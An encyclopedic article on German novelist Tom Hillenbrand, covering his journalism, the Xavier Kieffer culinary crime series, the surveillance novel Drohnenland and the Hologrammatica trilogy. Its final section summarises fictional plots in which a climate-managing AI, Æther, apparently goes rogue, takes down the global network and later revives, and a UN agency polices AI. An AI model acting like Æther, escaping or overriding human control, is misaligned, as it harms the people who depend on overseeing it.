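# Tom Hillenbrand: from business journalist to science fiction novelist

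## How did a business journalist become a novelist?

Tom Hillenbrand, born in Hamburg in 1972, is a German novelist who worked as a business and technology journalist until 2010. He made his name with crime novels about Xavier Kieffer, a Luxembourg chef and amateur detective, and then with near-future science fiction, which extends today's technology and politics some decades ahead. His main science fiction books are *Drohnenland* (2014), about a European surveillance state, and the three Hologrammatica novels, about a world after an AI crisis.

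### Training and journalism

Accounts of what Hillenbrand studied differ. On his website he writes that he studied politics. His publisher, Kiepenheuer & Witsch in Cologne, says European politics in the author's note to *Goldenes Gift*, the seventh Kieffer novel. *Vita*, a short biography on Deutsche Telekom's digital responsibility pages, closely follows the publisher's wording. *Tom Hillenbrand*, a biography for the 2016 re:publica, a yearly Berlin conference on digital society, lists degrees in political science and economics from Duisburg University. These accounts can all be true, since European politics is a plausible specialism within a politics degree. But only the re:publica biography names a university or mentions an economics degree, which would partly explain his choice of subjects.

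Hillenbrand entered journalism through a Volontariat, the paid traineeship with which most German journalists start, at the Georg von Holtzbrinck school for business journalists. He then worked as a reporter and correspondent for employers that included the business daily Financial Times Deutschland and Spiegel Online, the news site of the magazine *Der Spiegel*. At Spiegel Online he rose to section editor (Ressortleiter), a post he held until 2010. He also wrote columns for the German edition of *WIRED* that were already a form of science fiction.

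Which section Hillenbrand ran is unclear. Neither he nor his publisher names it, and neither do Deutsche Telekom or re:publica. In his English summary of his career, he says he covered technology and business, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the section. Some later biographies call him a Redakteur, an ordinary staff editor, which is consistent with his having run a section because a Ressortleiter (section head) is also a Redakteur.

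Hillenbrand kept writing about companies after he left his job as a business journalist. Under the pen name Tom König, he published books on bad customer service. Biggi Müller, who recommends books for BRF, the German-language public broadcaster in Belgium, attributed *Ich bin ein Kunde, holt mich hier raus* ("I'm a customer, get me out of here") to him when she presented his third crime novel. The title of a later book, *Ihr Anruf ist uns nichtig!* (König, 2016), twists the phrase "your call is important to us" into its opposite. One passage in it deals with Max Maulwurf, the cartoon mole that the German railway has used since 1993 to keep passengers good-humoured about its building sites. The mole's cheek makes König grin despite his foul mood. He then looks into the mascot and finds posters, leaflets, a Facebook page and a plush toy. The passage starts with a customer's irritation and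 moves on to how the company manages it. Kieffer's cases start in much the same way, with a cook as the customer.

### The first Kieffer novel

Kiepenheuer & Witsch published *Teufelsfrucht*, the first Kieffer novel, on 18 April 2011, the year after Hillenbrand left Spiegel Online. Because a 304-page novel takes time to write and publish, he may well have begun it while he still had the job, but this is a guess from the dates. He doesn't explain on his website why he left, beyond remarking that he "morphed into a full-time novelist".

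In 1997 Hillenbrand did a traineeship of several months with the European Union on the Kirchberg, the plateau above Luxembourg City where the EU has its offices. According to Müller, the young Hillenbrand, a keen amateur cook, fell in love with the country. In *Rieslingspaschtéit oder Huesenziwwi* (2022), an interview in the Luxembourg museum magazine MuseoMag, he called the traineeship his original tie to the place. Asked whether Xavier Bettel, then prime minister, had inspired the name of his chef, Xavier Kieffer, Hillenbrand said no. He believed Bettel was still a city alderman when he invented Kieffer, and he had not heard of him. He said Kieffer has no real model and simply walked in through the door one day.

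He chose the setting more deliberately. Luxembourg City is built on two levels, with the European quarter on the heights and old districts in the valley among the remains of the fortress. Kieffer's restaurant, the Deux Églises, occupies a former fortress building in the lower town. Hillenbrand told MuseoMag that Kieffer likes to dig himself in and hide from the world, and that the lower town's defiant look suits him.

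Kieffer was once an award-winning chef, but he gave up haute cuisine for bean soup, braised rabbit and Riesling pâté. He is a useful detective for a writer with Hillenbrand's background. A cook buys from oil dealers, fishmongers and chocolate makers, so he has an everyday reason to know the people whose businesses are the scenes of the crimes, and he knows enough to notice when a product is wrong. Because he has left haute cuisine, he can also look at it with some distance.

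Hillenbrand says that Kieffer solves a murder and uncovers a food scandal in every volume of the series, and the first book already follows this pattern. A well-known Parisian restaurant critic dies in the Deux Églises, and the police suspect its owner, Kieffer. Then Kieffer's old mentor disappears. While looking for him, Kieffer comes across an unknown fruit with an extraordinary taste, which unscrupulous multinational food companies are keenly interested in. *Fruit of the Devil (Xavier Kieffer 1)*, Kiepenheuer & Witsch's catalogue entry for foreign publishers, describes the book's subject as the methods of the food industry and the rivalry among star chefs.

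### Nine cases

Later volumes often open in a similar way, with someone in the trade vanishing or dying and Kieffer tracing the goods. In *Deadly Olives (Xavier Kieffer 4)*, a friend who deals in olive oil fails to turn up for a trip. He has gone to Italy alone, and nobody has heard from him since. Kieffer searches for him and finds an abandoned mill, tanks of strange-smelling oil and armed men pumping the oil into a truck. *Bitter Chocolate (Xavier Kieffer 6)* centres on the murder of a woman named Ketti, who bought fair-trade cocoa from a mysterious plantation in West Africa. The Congolese ambassador to Luxembourg dies at about the same time. *Red Gold (Xavier Kieffer 2)* begins with an alleged case of fish poisoning in Paris, which leads Kieffer into the world of sushi, where some fish cost more than gold.

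Two of the books begin with events less closely tied to cooking. *The Last Harvest (Xavier Kieffer 3)* opens in a beer tent at Luxembourg's summer fair, where a stranger hands Kieffer a magnetic card containing computer codes. The next morning, the man lies dead under the city's Red Bridge. In the fifth case, according to BRF, a rare 1939 edition of a restaurant guide disappears during a party at the Paris museum of the guide's publisher. Several people have already died because of the book, and the French president eventually asks the cook for help.

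| Case | German title | In English | Released | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Teufelsfrucht* | Fruit of the Devil | 18 April 2011 | Food companies and a new flavour |
| 2 | *Rotes Gold* | Red Gold | 19 April 2012 | Fish for sushi |
| 3 | *Letzte Ernte* | The Last Harvest | 20 June 2013 | A card with computer codes |
| 4 | *Tödliche Oliven* | Deadly Olives | 6 November 2014 | Olive oil |
| 5 | *Gefährliche Empfehlungen* | Dangerous Recommendations | about 2017 | A restaurant guide of 1939 |
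| 6 | *Bittere Schokolade* | Bitter Chocolate | 8 November 2018 | Cocoa |
| 7 | *Goldenes Gift* | Golden Poison | 2021 | Honey |
| 8 | *Verhängnisvoller Champagner* | Fatal Champagne | 6 November 2025 | Sparkling wine |
| 9 | *Höllenfang* | A Catch from Hell | 5 November 2026 | Farmed salmon |

BRF's remark that it had presented the first case six years earlier gives the date of the fifth. The eighth came out in November 2025, as BRF had announced that spring. It takes Kieffer from Paris to Reims and back to Luxembourg. In *Fatal Champagne (Xavier Kieffer 8)*, the publisher promises secrets of the great champagne houses, and sparkling wine that does not deserve the name. The first four books took less than four years. The next four took eleven, during which Hillenbrand also wrote the Hologrammatica novels, a historical novel and a thriller about cryptocurrency.

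Even so, the novels about the chef Xavier Kieffer have outsold Hillenbrand's other books. In *A Catch from Hell (Xavier Kieffer 9)*, Kiepenheuer & Witsch puts sales of the series at 900,000 copies and of all his books at one million. These are round advertising figures and may not date from the same month, but they suggest that about nine in ten of the books Hillenbrand has sold are Kieffer novels. Most of their readers are probably in the German-speaking countries and Luxembourg, where the first two novels spent months at the top of the bestseller list. Publishers in six other countries bought the first novel, but the catalogue lists only a Slovak buyer for the fourth and only a Greek one for the sixth.

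### How salmon farming becomes a crime plot

Hillenbrand's explanation of the economics behind *Höllenfang*, the ninth case, shows how he gets from an economic subject to a murder. When the book came out, Kneip (2026) asked him about his research on fish farming in *Den Tom Hillenbrand am Interview*, an interview for the broadcaster RTL in Luxembourg. He said that 20 to 25 percent of farmed fish die before harvest, and that people would probably never accept such a death rate among cattle, sheep or pigs. He named no source for the figure. He added that better farms exist. Some float in the sea or in a fjord and catch the waste before it reaches open water, while others stand on land and circulate their own water. Both kinds raise costs, steeply for the farms on land, and so far consumers do not seem willing to pay the difference.

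That is a business problem, and Guy Molyneux solves it at the start of the novel. Molyneux, a Breton who once cooked with Kieffer at a Paris fish restaurant, opens his own restaurant in Deauville, on the Normandy coast. He serves only sustainable fish, which he gets from a start-up that farms them in a new, more humane way. Kieffer and his girlfriend, the restaurant critic Valérie Gabin, travel there for the opening. Overnight the restaurant burns down and Molyneux disappears.

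Kieffer learns that two other expensive fish restaurants, in Copenhagen and The Hague, burned within the same hour, so the arsonists are organised, work across borders and have something against a particular kind of restaurant. The likely motive is the price gap from Hillenbrand's research, because if diners can get used to paying for cleanly farmed fish, whoever earns money from the cheap kind stands to lose. Kieffer ignores police warnings and follows the trail through Luxembourg to Scotland. In the publisher's outline, it leads to a "fish mafia" that kills to protect its profits. Tageblatt's *Höllenanfang* (2026), a review in the Luxembourg daily whose headline gets the novel's title wrong, reveals that the salmon business has cost Molyneux his life.

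The reporting and the invention are fairly easy to tell apart here. Hillenbrand presents dead fish, waste in the fjords and the cost of closed tanks as facts about the real industry, and the simultaneous arson and the killers as part of the thriller's fictional plot.

The book also deals with food delivery. Kieffer refuses on principle to work with delivery services, yet riders for a fictional company called Chow Wow keep turning up at the Deux Églises to collect orders that nobody there has taken, because somebody is misusing his address. Hillenbrand told Kneip that he had long been interested in the many frauds built on delivery services and the trouble regulators have with them. He considered giving them a whole Kieffer novel but decided that they fitted well into this one and that the subject was now exhausted. Delivery firms also appear in his science fiction satire *Lieferdienst*, in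 which only the fastest earns money, according to Goethe-Institut's *Death Was Not Ordered*.

Kieffer's character lets Hillenbrand comment on food fashions without lecturing. Hillenbrand told Kneip that the chef is "old school", a man who long kept a half-analogue mobile phone and finds social media and queues for fashionable food very odd. But Kieffer is no fool, and he watches what the hype does to the food. In *Höllenfang* he has to cook in a food truck for the first time.

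Hillenbrand's comments give little reason to think he moved to fiction to gain more influence than a reporter has. When Kneip asked whether nine books had changed anything, Hillenbrand said he hoped readers had become more alert to problems in the food industry. He thought the industry doesn't care what he writes, because a company worth 90 billion can ignore any author. He said it can largely ignore journalists and Foodwatch, a consumer campaign group, too. He still expects to write further cases because he keeps reading about new scandals.

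### The film that has not come

Around 2017, BRF reported that a Kieffer film was coming, with the German actor Moritz Bleibtreu in the lead. In 2021, Hillenbrand still said on his website that the books were being made into a movie. At some point the film became a television series. The Iris Group, a production company with a Luxembourg arm called Iris Productions, lists six 52-minute episodes based on the first three novels, with dialogue in Luxembourgish, German, French and English. The listing shows the year 2025 beside the title.

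That year passed without a series. On 2 December 2026, Hillenbrand presented *Höllenfang* in Grevenmacher, Luxembourg, where more than 400 people had registered for the reading. Someone in the audience asked when Kieffer would investigate on television, and he answered that people would have to stay patient, according to Tageblatt's *Tom Hillenbrand hat die Hoffnung auf eine Xavier-Kieffer-Verfilmung noch nicht aufgegeben* (2026). Nicolas Steil of Iris Productions, whom Hillenbrand described as persistent, holds the rights, and Hillenbrand had not given up hope.

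### Coffee, dice and bitcoin

Hillenbrand has used the same method on other trades outside the Kieffer novels. *Der Kaffeedieb* ("The Coffee Thief") is set in the late 17th century, when the Ottomans controlled the coffee trade, and builds on the true story of how the Dutch stole coffee plants and broke that monopoly. Hillenbrand calls the novel "a kind of Ocean's Eleven with musketeers and powdered wigs". The monopoly plays the same role as the price of salmon in *Höllenfang*, because it makes a few plants valuable enough for people to risk their lives over them.

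The research for that period also added to his interest in surveillance. The re:publica conference described the novel as a book about espionage and surveillance, and Hillenbrand turned a talk he gave there into an essay, "The King's NSA". It traces mass surveillance back to the Baroque era, when rulers such as Louis XIV controlled information through letters and ciphers. Another essay, "Bits & Bites", treats food as a technology and traces its innovations from the Stone Age to the chocolate bar.

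*Drachenväter* ("Dragonfathers"), which Hillenbrand wrote with Konrad Lischka, is non-fiction. Over 360 illustrated pages, it tells the history of role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which players act out an adventure. It traces the games back to early fantasy stories and the Prussian army's war simulations, and treats them as the first virtual worlds, created without computers. Hundreds of fans crowdfunded the book. Hillenbrand still plays such games himself, with paper, pencil and dice.

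*Montecrypto* (2021) is the novel closest to Hillenbrand's earlier work as a business journalist. Greg Hollister, a start-up founder and bitcoin enthusiast, dies in a plane crash and leaves billions of dollars in cryptocurrency hidden somewhere. Ed Dante, a private detective in Los Angeles, is hired to find the money, which the FBI, Chinese hackers and Russian criminals are also after. Hillenbrand discussed the making of the book in a live broadcast on 8 April 2021, which Tischer (2021) had announced for the literary website literaturcafe.de in *Tom Hillenbrand über seinen Thriller »Montecrypto«*. Introducing the podcast in *Tom Hillenbrand über Montecrypto, das Schreiben und den Bitcoin*, Tischer (2021) reported that Hillenbrand had gone to Los Angeles for research. Hillenbrand also spoke about the plot and what digital money means for society and politics. Tischer thought that readers would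 learn a fair amount from the thriller about bitcoin, cryptocurrencies in general and the "Bitcoin Bros" who promote them.

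## What future does Drohnenland describe, and why did he write it?

*Drohnenland*, Hillenbrand's first science fiction novel, came out on 15 May 2014, between his third and fourth crime novels about the chef Kieffer. It was less of a departure from those books than it looks, because it is also a crime novel. It is subtitled *Kriminalroman* (crime novel) and opens with a tired detective standing over a body in the rain. Freitag (2026) calls it a relatively classic crime story in a digital surveillance state in *Ermitteln im Überwachungsstaat*, an article for the German Catholic news agency KNA.

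On his website, Hillenbrand calls the novel's Union "the perfect surveillance state", but he doesn't say there when he began the book or how he got the idea. The book may be a response to Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service. Krüger (2015), in *Überwachen in Demokratien und in Diktaturen*, a speech given in New York, dates that news to June 2013, eleven months before the novel appeared.

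The timing suggests that he had at least started the book before June 2013. If he had begun then, he would have had little more than half a year to write it, because a publisher needs some months to edit and print 432 pages. The third Kieffer novel came out that month, so he had probably been free for a new project since the spring. But some authors write thrillers that fast, so the question stays open. The novel's subject is only weak evidence. Snowden's files dealt with intelligence services that collect communications on a huge scale, while the novel's opening chapters are mostly about police drones, tracked cars and forecasts. But in those chapters Europol also holds all the phone calls and emails of one witness.

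Hillenbrand wanted readers to discuss surveillance. In an undated interview, Deutsche Telekom asked him whether everything technically feasible would one day become reality. He said probably not everything, and called the novel a dystopia, "truly a worst-case scenario". But he thought that the right algorithms would make very close surveillance possible within three to five years, and that only the political will was missing. He couldn't believe that people in Germany wanted it, and he worried that they were talking about it so little.

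### The Union in 2045

*Drone State*, Kiepenheuer & Witsch's English catalogue entry for the novel, dates the story to 2045. The Union has taken over political, military and police power from the nation states and is a great power alongside Brazil, Korea and Japan. The Netherlands lies below sea level, and Brussels has a subtropical monsoon.

Hillenbrand describes the politics of *Drohnenland* through its narrator, Aart van der Westerhuizen, a chief inspector at Europol. Europol now polices 37 member states and eight associated territories, and his boss complains that it has fewer officers than Paris has dustmen. In six weeks, the Union will vote on a new constitution and Britain's exit will take effect. Hillenbrand published the novel two years before the real British referendum. Westerhuizen fought in North Africa in the "Solar War", and Union troops known as cohesion forces are still there.

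The dead man is Vittorio Pazzi, a liberal member of the European Parliament from northern Italy. Someone has shot him in the head in a disused field 31 kilometres west of Brussels, with a type of rifle that only soldiers and police may use. Westerhuizen's prefect, Jerôme Vogel, gives him 48 hours to come up with a story for the Commission, the Parliament and the public that makes Pazzi look as boring as possible, even if the case isn't solved by then.

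Westerhuizen works with the data analyst Ava Bittman and uses Europol's investigation computer, Terry, mostly through her. Its official name, TEREISIAS, recalls Tiresias, the blind seer of Greek myth. They identify a suspect surprisingly quickly, but Westerhuizen then finds signs that somebody has tampered with the digital trail. He also learns that two other deputies, one Swiss and one Portuguese, have also died in suspicious circumstances. A well-known reporter directs him to John Tallan, whose company makes the "specs", the networked glasses that everyone wears. His investigation then uncovers a conspiracy that threatens the whole Union.

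Tallan's role makes the novel about more than an overbearing state, since a private company sells the glasses through which people see, search and record. In *Techno thrillers, real life surveillance and data technology*, the literary scholar Henderson (2020) discusses Hillenbrand alongside Marc Elsberg, author of the data thriller *Zero*, and places their books in a security landscape marked by globalisation and privatisation.

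### Inside a copied crime scene

Police in the novel seldom need to visit a crime scene because they can enter a computer-generated copy of it. The German word for such a copy is *Spiegelung*, or "mirroring". The first one in the book reproduces the field where Pazzi died.

The investigation begins with collecting data. Survey drones rarely fly over this area, so the forensic team has to gather nearly everything afresh. Small camera drones called Colibris circle the body and photograph it from every angle. Molecular scanners called Mollys search for traces, although they work badly in the rain. Westerhuizen orders a scan of at least two square kilometres. Pazzi's own health monitor recorded his death at 02:19, and his specs had sent a last message.

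The computer then calculates a three-dimensional model of the field and the body from hundreds of thousands of pictures. The model shows the scene at 03:29, 92 minutes before Westerhuizen arrived, without the footprints that the forensic team has left since. To enter it, he and Bittman lie down in a special room at Europol, each wearing a cap and a patch on the chest. They inhale a drug that eases the brain into the simulation. Frequent visits without the drug can cause amnesia.

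Inside, Bittman stops the rain and brings up the sun. Labels appear beside the wounds, and a red line leads from the body to a branch in a poplar 104 metres away. When she restores the original weather, Westerhuizen sees that Pazzi could hardly have spotted the gunman. Traces of shoe leather show where Pazzi left the road, so Bittman can make him walk from there to his death over and over, in real time and in slow motion. Finally, a faceless man holding the rifle appears on the branch. The computer has reconstructed him from traces of clothing and equipment.

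Vogel then lets Westerhuizen enter the Mirrorspace proper as a "Ghost". Normally only the secret service may enter, because it is expensive and uses enormous computing power. The mirroring in the field copies one place at one past moment, whereas Henderson (2020), in *Crime and Detection in a Virtually Mobile World*, describes the Mirrorspace as an alternate reality that runs parallel to current time and space. She contrasts the almost unlimited movement of data and simulations with the restricted movement of the people under surveillance.

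### How far the police can trust the copy

Everything in a mirroring looks equally solid, but the evidence behind it varies widely. Cameras photographed the wound, but nobody filmed the walk across the field, so Terry worked out Pazzi's gait from thousands of hours of older footage. When Pazzi paces about before the shot, Westerhuizen notes that this is only how Terry interprets the sequence of steps. The gunman is mostly conjecture. According to Lars Schmeink's article *Droneland* (Tor Online, 2026), a technician in the television version treats reconstructions with a reliability below 75 percent as too weak to use. Schmeink objects that a quarter is a lot of uncertainty when the police want to arrest someone for murder.

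Data can also be missing or false. According to the records, no drone crossed the field in the two days before the murder and no car stopped beside it. Every car with a European number plate sends out a location signal, which the authorities must store indefinitely under the Enhanced Privacy Act. But early in the novel, Bittman explains that a skilled criminal can imitate the signal of another registered car and go unnoticed until its owner reports it stolen. Another possible clue comes before this, when Westerhuizen looks around the field. Drones are already photographing it, and he has no idea who gave the order.

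A scene in Pazzi's flat raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Westerhuizen finds several statues by Alberto Giacometti and uses his specs to check whether they are genuine. Scanning doesn't settle it, because a printer has made the copies in the original alloy from scans accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. He then looks up one statue and learns that the original is in São Paulo. He couldn't check a forged crime scene this way, because the original would be gone.

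Henderson finds in the novel a warning against blind trust in digital data, which people can easily manipulate. Police habits in the book increase the risk. Westerhuizen climbs the virtual poplar himself because the murderer had to climb the real one, and he insists on seeing Pazzi's flat in person. Vogel sympathises but tells him to make his longer trips by mirroring, because travel takes too much time. The prefect also reveals that the next version of Terry should eventually work directly with the inspectors, without an analyst. That would remove the one person whose job is to question the machine closely. Once nobody checks the virtual copy against the real place, anyone who can alter the data can mislead the police about what happened.

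### What Terry predicts

Terry also calculates what people are likely to do next. These forecasts go wrong in a different way from records, because a person may not act as predicted even when the probability is well founded.

Some of Terry's predictions are useful. Westerhuizen wants to question Peter Heuberger, a parliamentary assistant and apparently Pazzi's partner, who has gone to Berlin. Terry gives an 87 percent chance that Heuberger will return the same day and a 10 percent chance that he will stay, and predicts which restaurant and hotel he would choose. But when Terry puts the likelihood that Pazzi would have backed the constitution at 57 percent, Westerhuizen takes this to mean that the computer can't tell. Terry also calculates a 93 percent probability that a professional would have aimed at the upper back, but this gunman aimed at the head.

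Criminals adapt to forecasts too. The software, Terry, has become so good at spotting human couriers in advance that smugglers have stopped using them. They now bring in weapons and drugs with small drones that cling to the underside of trains and lorries and switch off all their systems so that scanners miss them.

The same methods expose everyone's private life, but the powerful have more control over who sees their data. The computer, Terry, puts the probability that Pazzi was gay at 95.1 percent, based on his speech, his taste in music and the places he visited. Because Pazzi was a member of parliament, Terry first cites the law and warns that it will log the query. Heuberger, who is only an assistant, has no such protection, and Bittman locates him within moments. The concierge in Pazzi's building, a Persian with a limited residence permit, looks frightened when Westerhuizen recites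 his home address.

Deutsche Telekom asked Hillenbrand whether the state could punish a murderer before the murder. He answered that current ethics allows punishment only for what people have actually done, and that even someone judged 96 or 97 percent likely to kill might not do it. If the police locked up a hundred people on accurate forecasts of 96 percent, about four of them would be in prison for murders they would never have committed. Hillenbrand also expected pressure from the tabloids, which he said would be furious after any murder that a computer could have foreseen.

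He thought such situations were getting closer because Europeans were discussing shared databases of potential terrorists. Without software, watching all these people would take tens of thousands of police officers. He asked whether it was right to put people who had done nothing under total surveillance, and he feared that the populist answer, better one too many behind bars than one too few, would gradually erode the legal system. In the same interview, he said that anyone who wants to improve the world needs quantifiable data. But he objects that the people who make the algorithms build in their own assumptions, which can be very wrong.

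Schmeink writes that nearly all the components of the novel's surveillance network exist in 2026, but nobody has combined them as thoroughly as in the novel. Dutch police use drones to catch speeding drivers, illegal parkers and graffiti sprayers, and police drones watched over the Eurovision Song Contest in Vienna. This fits Hillenbrand's view that the technology would arrive before the political will.

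### Monsieur Leclerq's ordinary life

Hillenbrand's columns for the German *WIRED* are set in the same world but deal with everyday life. The e-book *Die Drohnen des Monsieur Leclerq* collected them in October 2016 and added one column that the magazine had not printed. Storytel's listing describes Leclerq as a man who leads a perfectly normal life by the standards of the future. He has to cope with paparazzi drones and virtual fashion advisers, takes flowers to his undead father, and plans his next holiday on Mars.

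Leclerq shares his surname with Europol's chief forensic scientist in the novel. When Westerhuizen asks Pazzi's wardrobe what to wear, a gaunt designer with a white ponytail appears on the door and recommends a light suit, a pale blue shirt and a scarf. The gadget is ridiculous but quite useful. Henderson writes about what people in the novel give up for convenience, and comic inventions like this help to explain why they might accept the loss.

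### Letters in 1684

Hillenbrand's essay *The King's NSA* looks to the past rather than the future, as does the title of the talk it is based on, *1684 statt 1984* ("1684 instead of 1984"). According to Nextory's listing, the 26-page English edition covers the Habsburgs' secret cipher office and Louis XIV's Black Chamber, and such kings had letters systematically opened and read.

*The King's NSA* (Hillenbrand, 2016) starts with Snowden and a windowless warehouse near Frankfurt's main station that houses part of DE-CIX, a huge exchange where internet providers pass data to one another. A member of its advisory board told a parliamentary committee in 2015 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had been tapping the exchange since 2009. The essay then goes back to the 1960s, when the NSA occupied several floors of the Frankfurt tower through which the post office routed German calls abroad.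 The tower stood on the site of a palace of the Thurn und Taxis family, who had supplied the Holy Roman Empire's postmasters since 1501 and in whose time spies in Frankfurt opened letters.

Hillenbrand acknowledges that snooping began before 1684. The Roman state had eavesdroppers, and Martin Luther published a treatise against the theft of letters in 1529. But he argues that rulers intercepted messages only sporadically until they had an effective bureaucracy, a growing flow of information and new threats to deal with. France led the way under Louis XIV, whose finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, sent officials to monasteries, town halls and palaces to seize documents for a central archive. Colbert was also responsible for checking inflammatory texts and suspicious letters.

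Historians support much of this. The New Republic's *The Colbert Report*, a review of a book by Jacob Soll, links the growth of state information management to the French monarchy's attempt to dominate a fractious country. Rule and Trotter's study of the ministry of Torcy, Louis XIV's foreign secretary from 1696, describes a modern state archive, discreet intelligence gathering and surveillance of the mails. Torcy is a better example for Hillenbrand's argument than Colbert's raids on libraries, which brought in papers on bookkeeping and justice, because reading such papers is not much like spying on the public. Colbert died in 1683, so the year in the title owes more to George Orwell's *1984* than to events in France.

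The comparison between the two ages is strongest when it concerns where surveillance happens. Letters, phone calls and data all pass through a few junctions, and whoever controls a junction can read the messages of people who have never heard of it. Frankfurt's long record illustrates this well, although it doesn't show that one system grew out of another. *Drohnenland* also fits the essay's three conditions, since it has a central administration, a constant stream of data, and terrorists and separatists.

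The likeness is weaker in what the watchers can learn. A clerk who opened letters had to read them one at a time. He found only what people had chosen to write, and very little about those who couldn't write. On his last night, Pazzi sends a single short message about dinner, yet the police can work out where he left the road, where he stopped and how he walked. Colbert's officials also couldn't compare one man's habits with a vast store of other cases and calculate the probability of his next move. Hillenbrand allows for such differences when he writes that Orwell's nightmare was already happening in 1684 "to some degree".

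## What do his later novels say about artificial intelligence?

In Hillenbrand's later science fiction, people have already built a machine far cleverer than themselves, lost control of it and outlawed the technology. *Hologrammatica* (15 February 2018), *Qube* (13 February 2020) and *Thanatopia* (13 March 2025) are crime stories, like *Drohnenland*, and all three take place in the same future. Their investigators deal with two inventions that are easy to confuse: AI, which the United Nations polices as a forbidden technology, and the Cogit, a digital copy of a human brain, which anyone with enough money can legally buy.

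### A half-empty world

In *Hologrammatica* (2018), Hillenbrand describes the late 21st century through Galahad Singh, a London detective who looks for missing people. Death Valley has just recorded 71 °C, and Paris will be too hot to bear by late May. Huge numbers of western Europeans have left for Siberia, where two new settlements near Yakutsk have room for four million people to begin with. A plague has also helped to empty the old cities, so even an ordinary employee can sometimes afford a top-floor flat in the Marais. According to Singh's search software, 10.3 million people have digital brains, a quarter of one percent of humanity, which implies a world population of about 4.1 billion, roughly half of today's.

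Holograms cover almost everything that is left. They hide scratches on furniture, put flowers on balconies and give people other faces. Terrorists blew up the Eiffel Tower decades ago, and the one tourists now admire is a projection twice as tall. Singh owns goggles that remove some of these holograms.

People in this world can disappear, which was very hard in the police state of *Drohnenland*. Singh has heard that early in the 21st century surveillance software could find anyone within seconds. After the Turing Incident, people disconnected it. He approves, because the software would put him out of work.

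### The Turing Incident

In *Qube*, Hillenbrand tells much of the incident's history through a documentary by a fictional reporter, Calvary Doyle. A computer called Æther stood in an underground facility on the Île de la Possession, a volcanic island between the Cape of Good Hope and Antarctica. It could analyse problems such as climate change on its own, work out technical solutions and put them into practice. According to the film, Æther then went mad, and its opponents bombarded the island with cruise missiles. The film doesn't explain what the machine had done. People later named the disaster after the mathematician Alan Turing, who had asked when a computer should count as a human's equal in intelligence.

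The dates given for the shutdown don't quite match. Doyle's film puts it in 2048 at one point and in 2045 at another, while the narrator of *Qube*, which takes place in 2091, puts it more than fifty years in the past. The best date is 2048, because it matches the prologue of the third novel.

The prologue of *Thanatopia* opens in the summer of 2049 and shows the incident as twelve-year-old Percy Singh, Galahad's elder brother, remembers it. Everyone calls the previous year's outage "the Downtime". The global data network was completely offline for months, and Percy couldn't play games, watch films or chat, so he read dozens of books. He knows that the UN's climate computer was to blame, but not whether somebody hacked it, it did the hacking itself, or a fault made it spread a virus. His father has told him that the UN has since limited how independently a computer may think. The assistant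 in Percy's earpiece, which was never very clever, can now hardly find the football results.

Forty years later, in 2088, soldiers from the UN's AI agency found Æther back in full working order on its island and blew it up for good. People in the novels call this second incident Turing II. An enthusiast in Doyle's film describes three groups of theories about it. Æther may have lain dormant for four decades and then restarted itself. A crime cartel or a large company may have switched it on because that was easier than building an AI from scratch. Or the agency may have staged the incident because no AI had appeared for forty years and the agency was about to lose much of its budget. The agency did become richer afterwards, which fits the third theory but doesn't prove it. Fran Bittner, an agent who took part in the operation, watches the film and mutters that the cartel theory is completely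 wrong.

### Hologrammatica: an opponent without a face

In the first novel, a lawyer hires Singh to find Juliette Perrotte, a 37-year-old programmer who missed a meeting in Paris. She was the chief developer at a small company that encrypts Cogits, and she has had her own brain replaced with one.

The procedure starts with a 24-hour artificial coma, during which a scanner records the patient's brain in enough detail for a computer to imitate it. A surgeon can then replace the brain with a Qube, a walnut-sized quantum computer that runs the copy. People who have done this call themselves quants, and everyone else calls them hollow heads. They can load their minds into "vessels", clones grown for the purpose.

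They have to be back within 21 days, or the Cogit crashes, its data are lost and the vessel dies. A Cogit running on a computer with no body crashes within milliseconds, and nobody knows why. Perrotte's boss tells Singh that programmers named the puzzle after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate and meet in some hidden place. The boss admits that his industry can copy a brain but doesn't know how one works.

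These limits make Hillenbrand's future more modest than some non-fiction forecasts. Henderson (2024), in *Nothing but a Vessel*, compares it with Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about minds uploaded into computers, and with Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people will live as software, which Hillenbrand's quants can't do. A character in *Qube* complains that the conversion makes nobody smarter or faster. Henderson objects that Hillenbrand doesn't explore the link between mind and body in any depth, even though it drives the plots of both *Hologrammatica* and *Qube*.

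Perrotte's encryption has three layers. The first protects a Cogit against copying, the second protects against running it in a vessel, and the third hides its contents. In *Qube*, Clifford Torus, a rich man in search of immortality, has captured a small-time arms dealer whose Cogit is badly protected. Four clones lie ready in the next room, so that a torturer can question the same man four times.

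According to the publisher KiWi's catalogue entry for *Hologrammatica*, Perrotte was in contact with a brilliant programmer, and the two were on the trail of a major secret. The programmer seems to have kidnapped her. The further Singh gets, the more he doubts that the programmer is human.

His doubt is hard to settle because appearances prove little in this world. At a party in Paris, Singh meets a woman called Francesca, who shows him ten lifeless bodies on tables, notices which man he likes best and returns a little later in that body. Her voice, build and movements have changed, but Singh still recognises her. He can only judge by how the person behaves, which is also how Turing proposed to judge a machine. An AI could pass for a human more easily here than in our world, since nobody expects a face or a name to be genuine.

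Audible's blurb for the *Hologrammatica* audiobook asks whether we are ready to give up control if AI can solve the world's problems. The question matters in the novel because people built the machine Æther to deal with the climate crisis, and forty years after they destroyed it, the climate is still in trouble. People in Singh's world put up with stupid software and unbearable summers in exchange for safety.

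### Qube: policing a forbidden technology

By 2091, more people want to try again. Doyle has just been investigating a story about AI when someone shoots him in the eye outside a London café. Fran Bittner has to find out what he knew. According to KiWi's *Qube*, it concerns the Turing Incident and the possibility that a second cube exists, with another superintelligence dormant in it.

Bittner works for UNANPAI, the United Nations Agency for the Non-Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence. Its name and methods recall the control of nuclear weapons. The plans for an AI, like those for the atomic bomb, are no secret, so the agency watches the materials and the people. The enthusiast in Doyle's film says that it controls the use of Qubes and registers all programmers, and complains that its agents can monitor anyone in almost every country without a court order. A treaty bans unlicensed AI,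 and Bittner's last case, which took four months undercover in California, shows how the agency enforces the ban. A religious sect there was building an AI because its members expected their saviour to be born from a machine. The members are now in prison in Death Valley.

UNANPAI keeps its most sensitive files on paper, in pale blue cardboard folders. It reasons that an AI could break into any digital archive but cannot reach paper. The director briefs Bittner in a log cabin in the Yukon, with no network for miles around and a rotary telephone on the desk.

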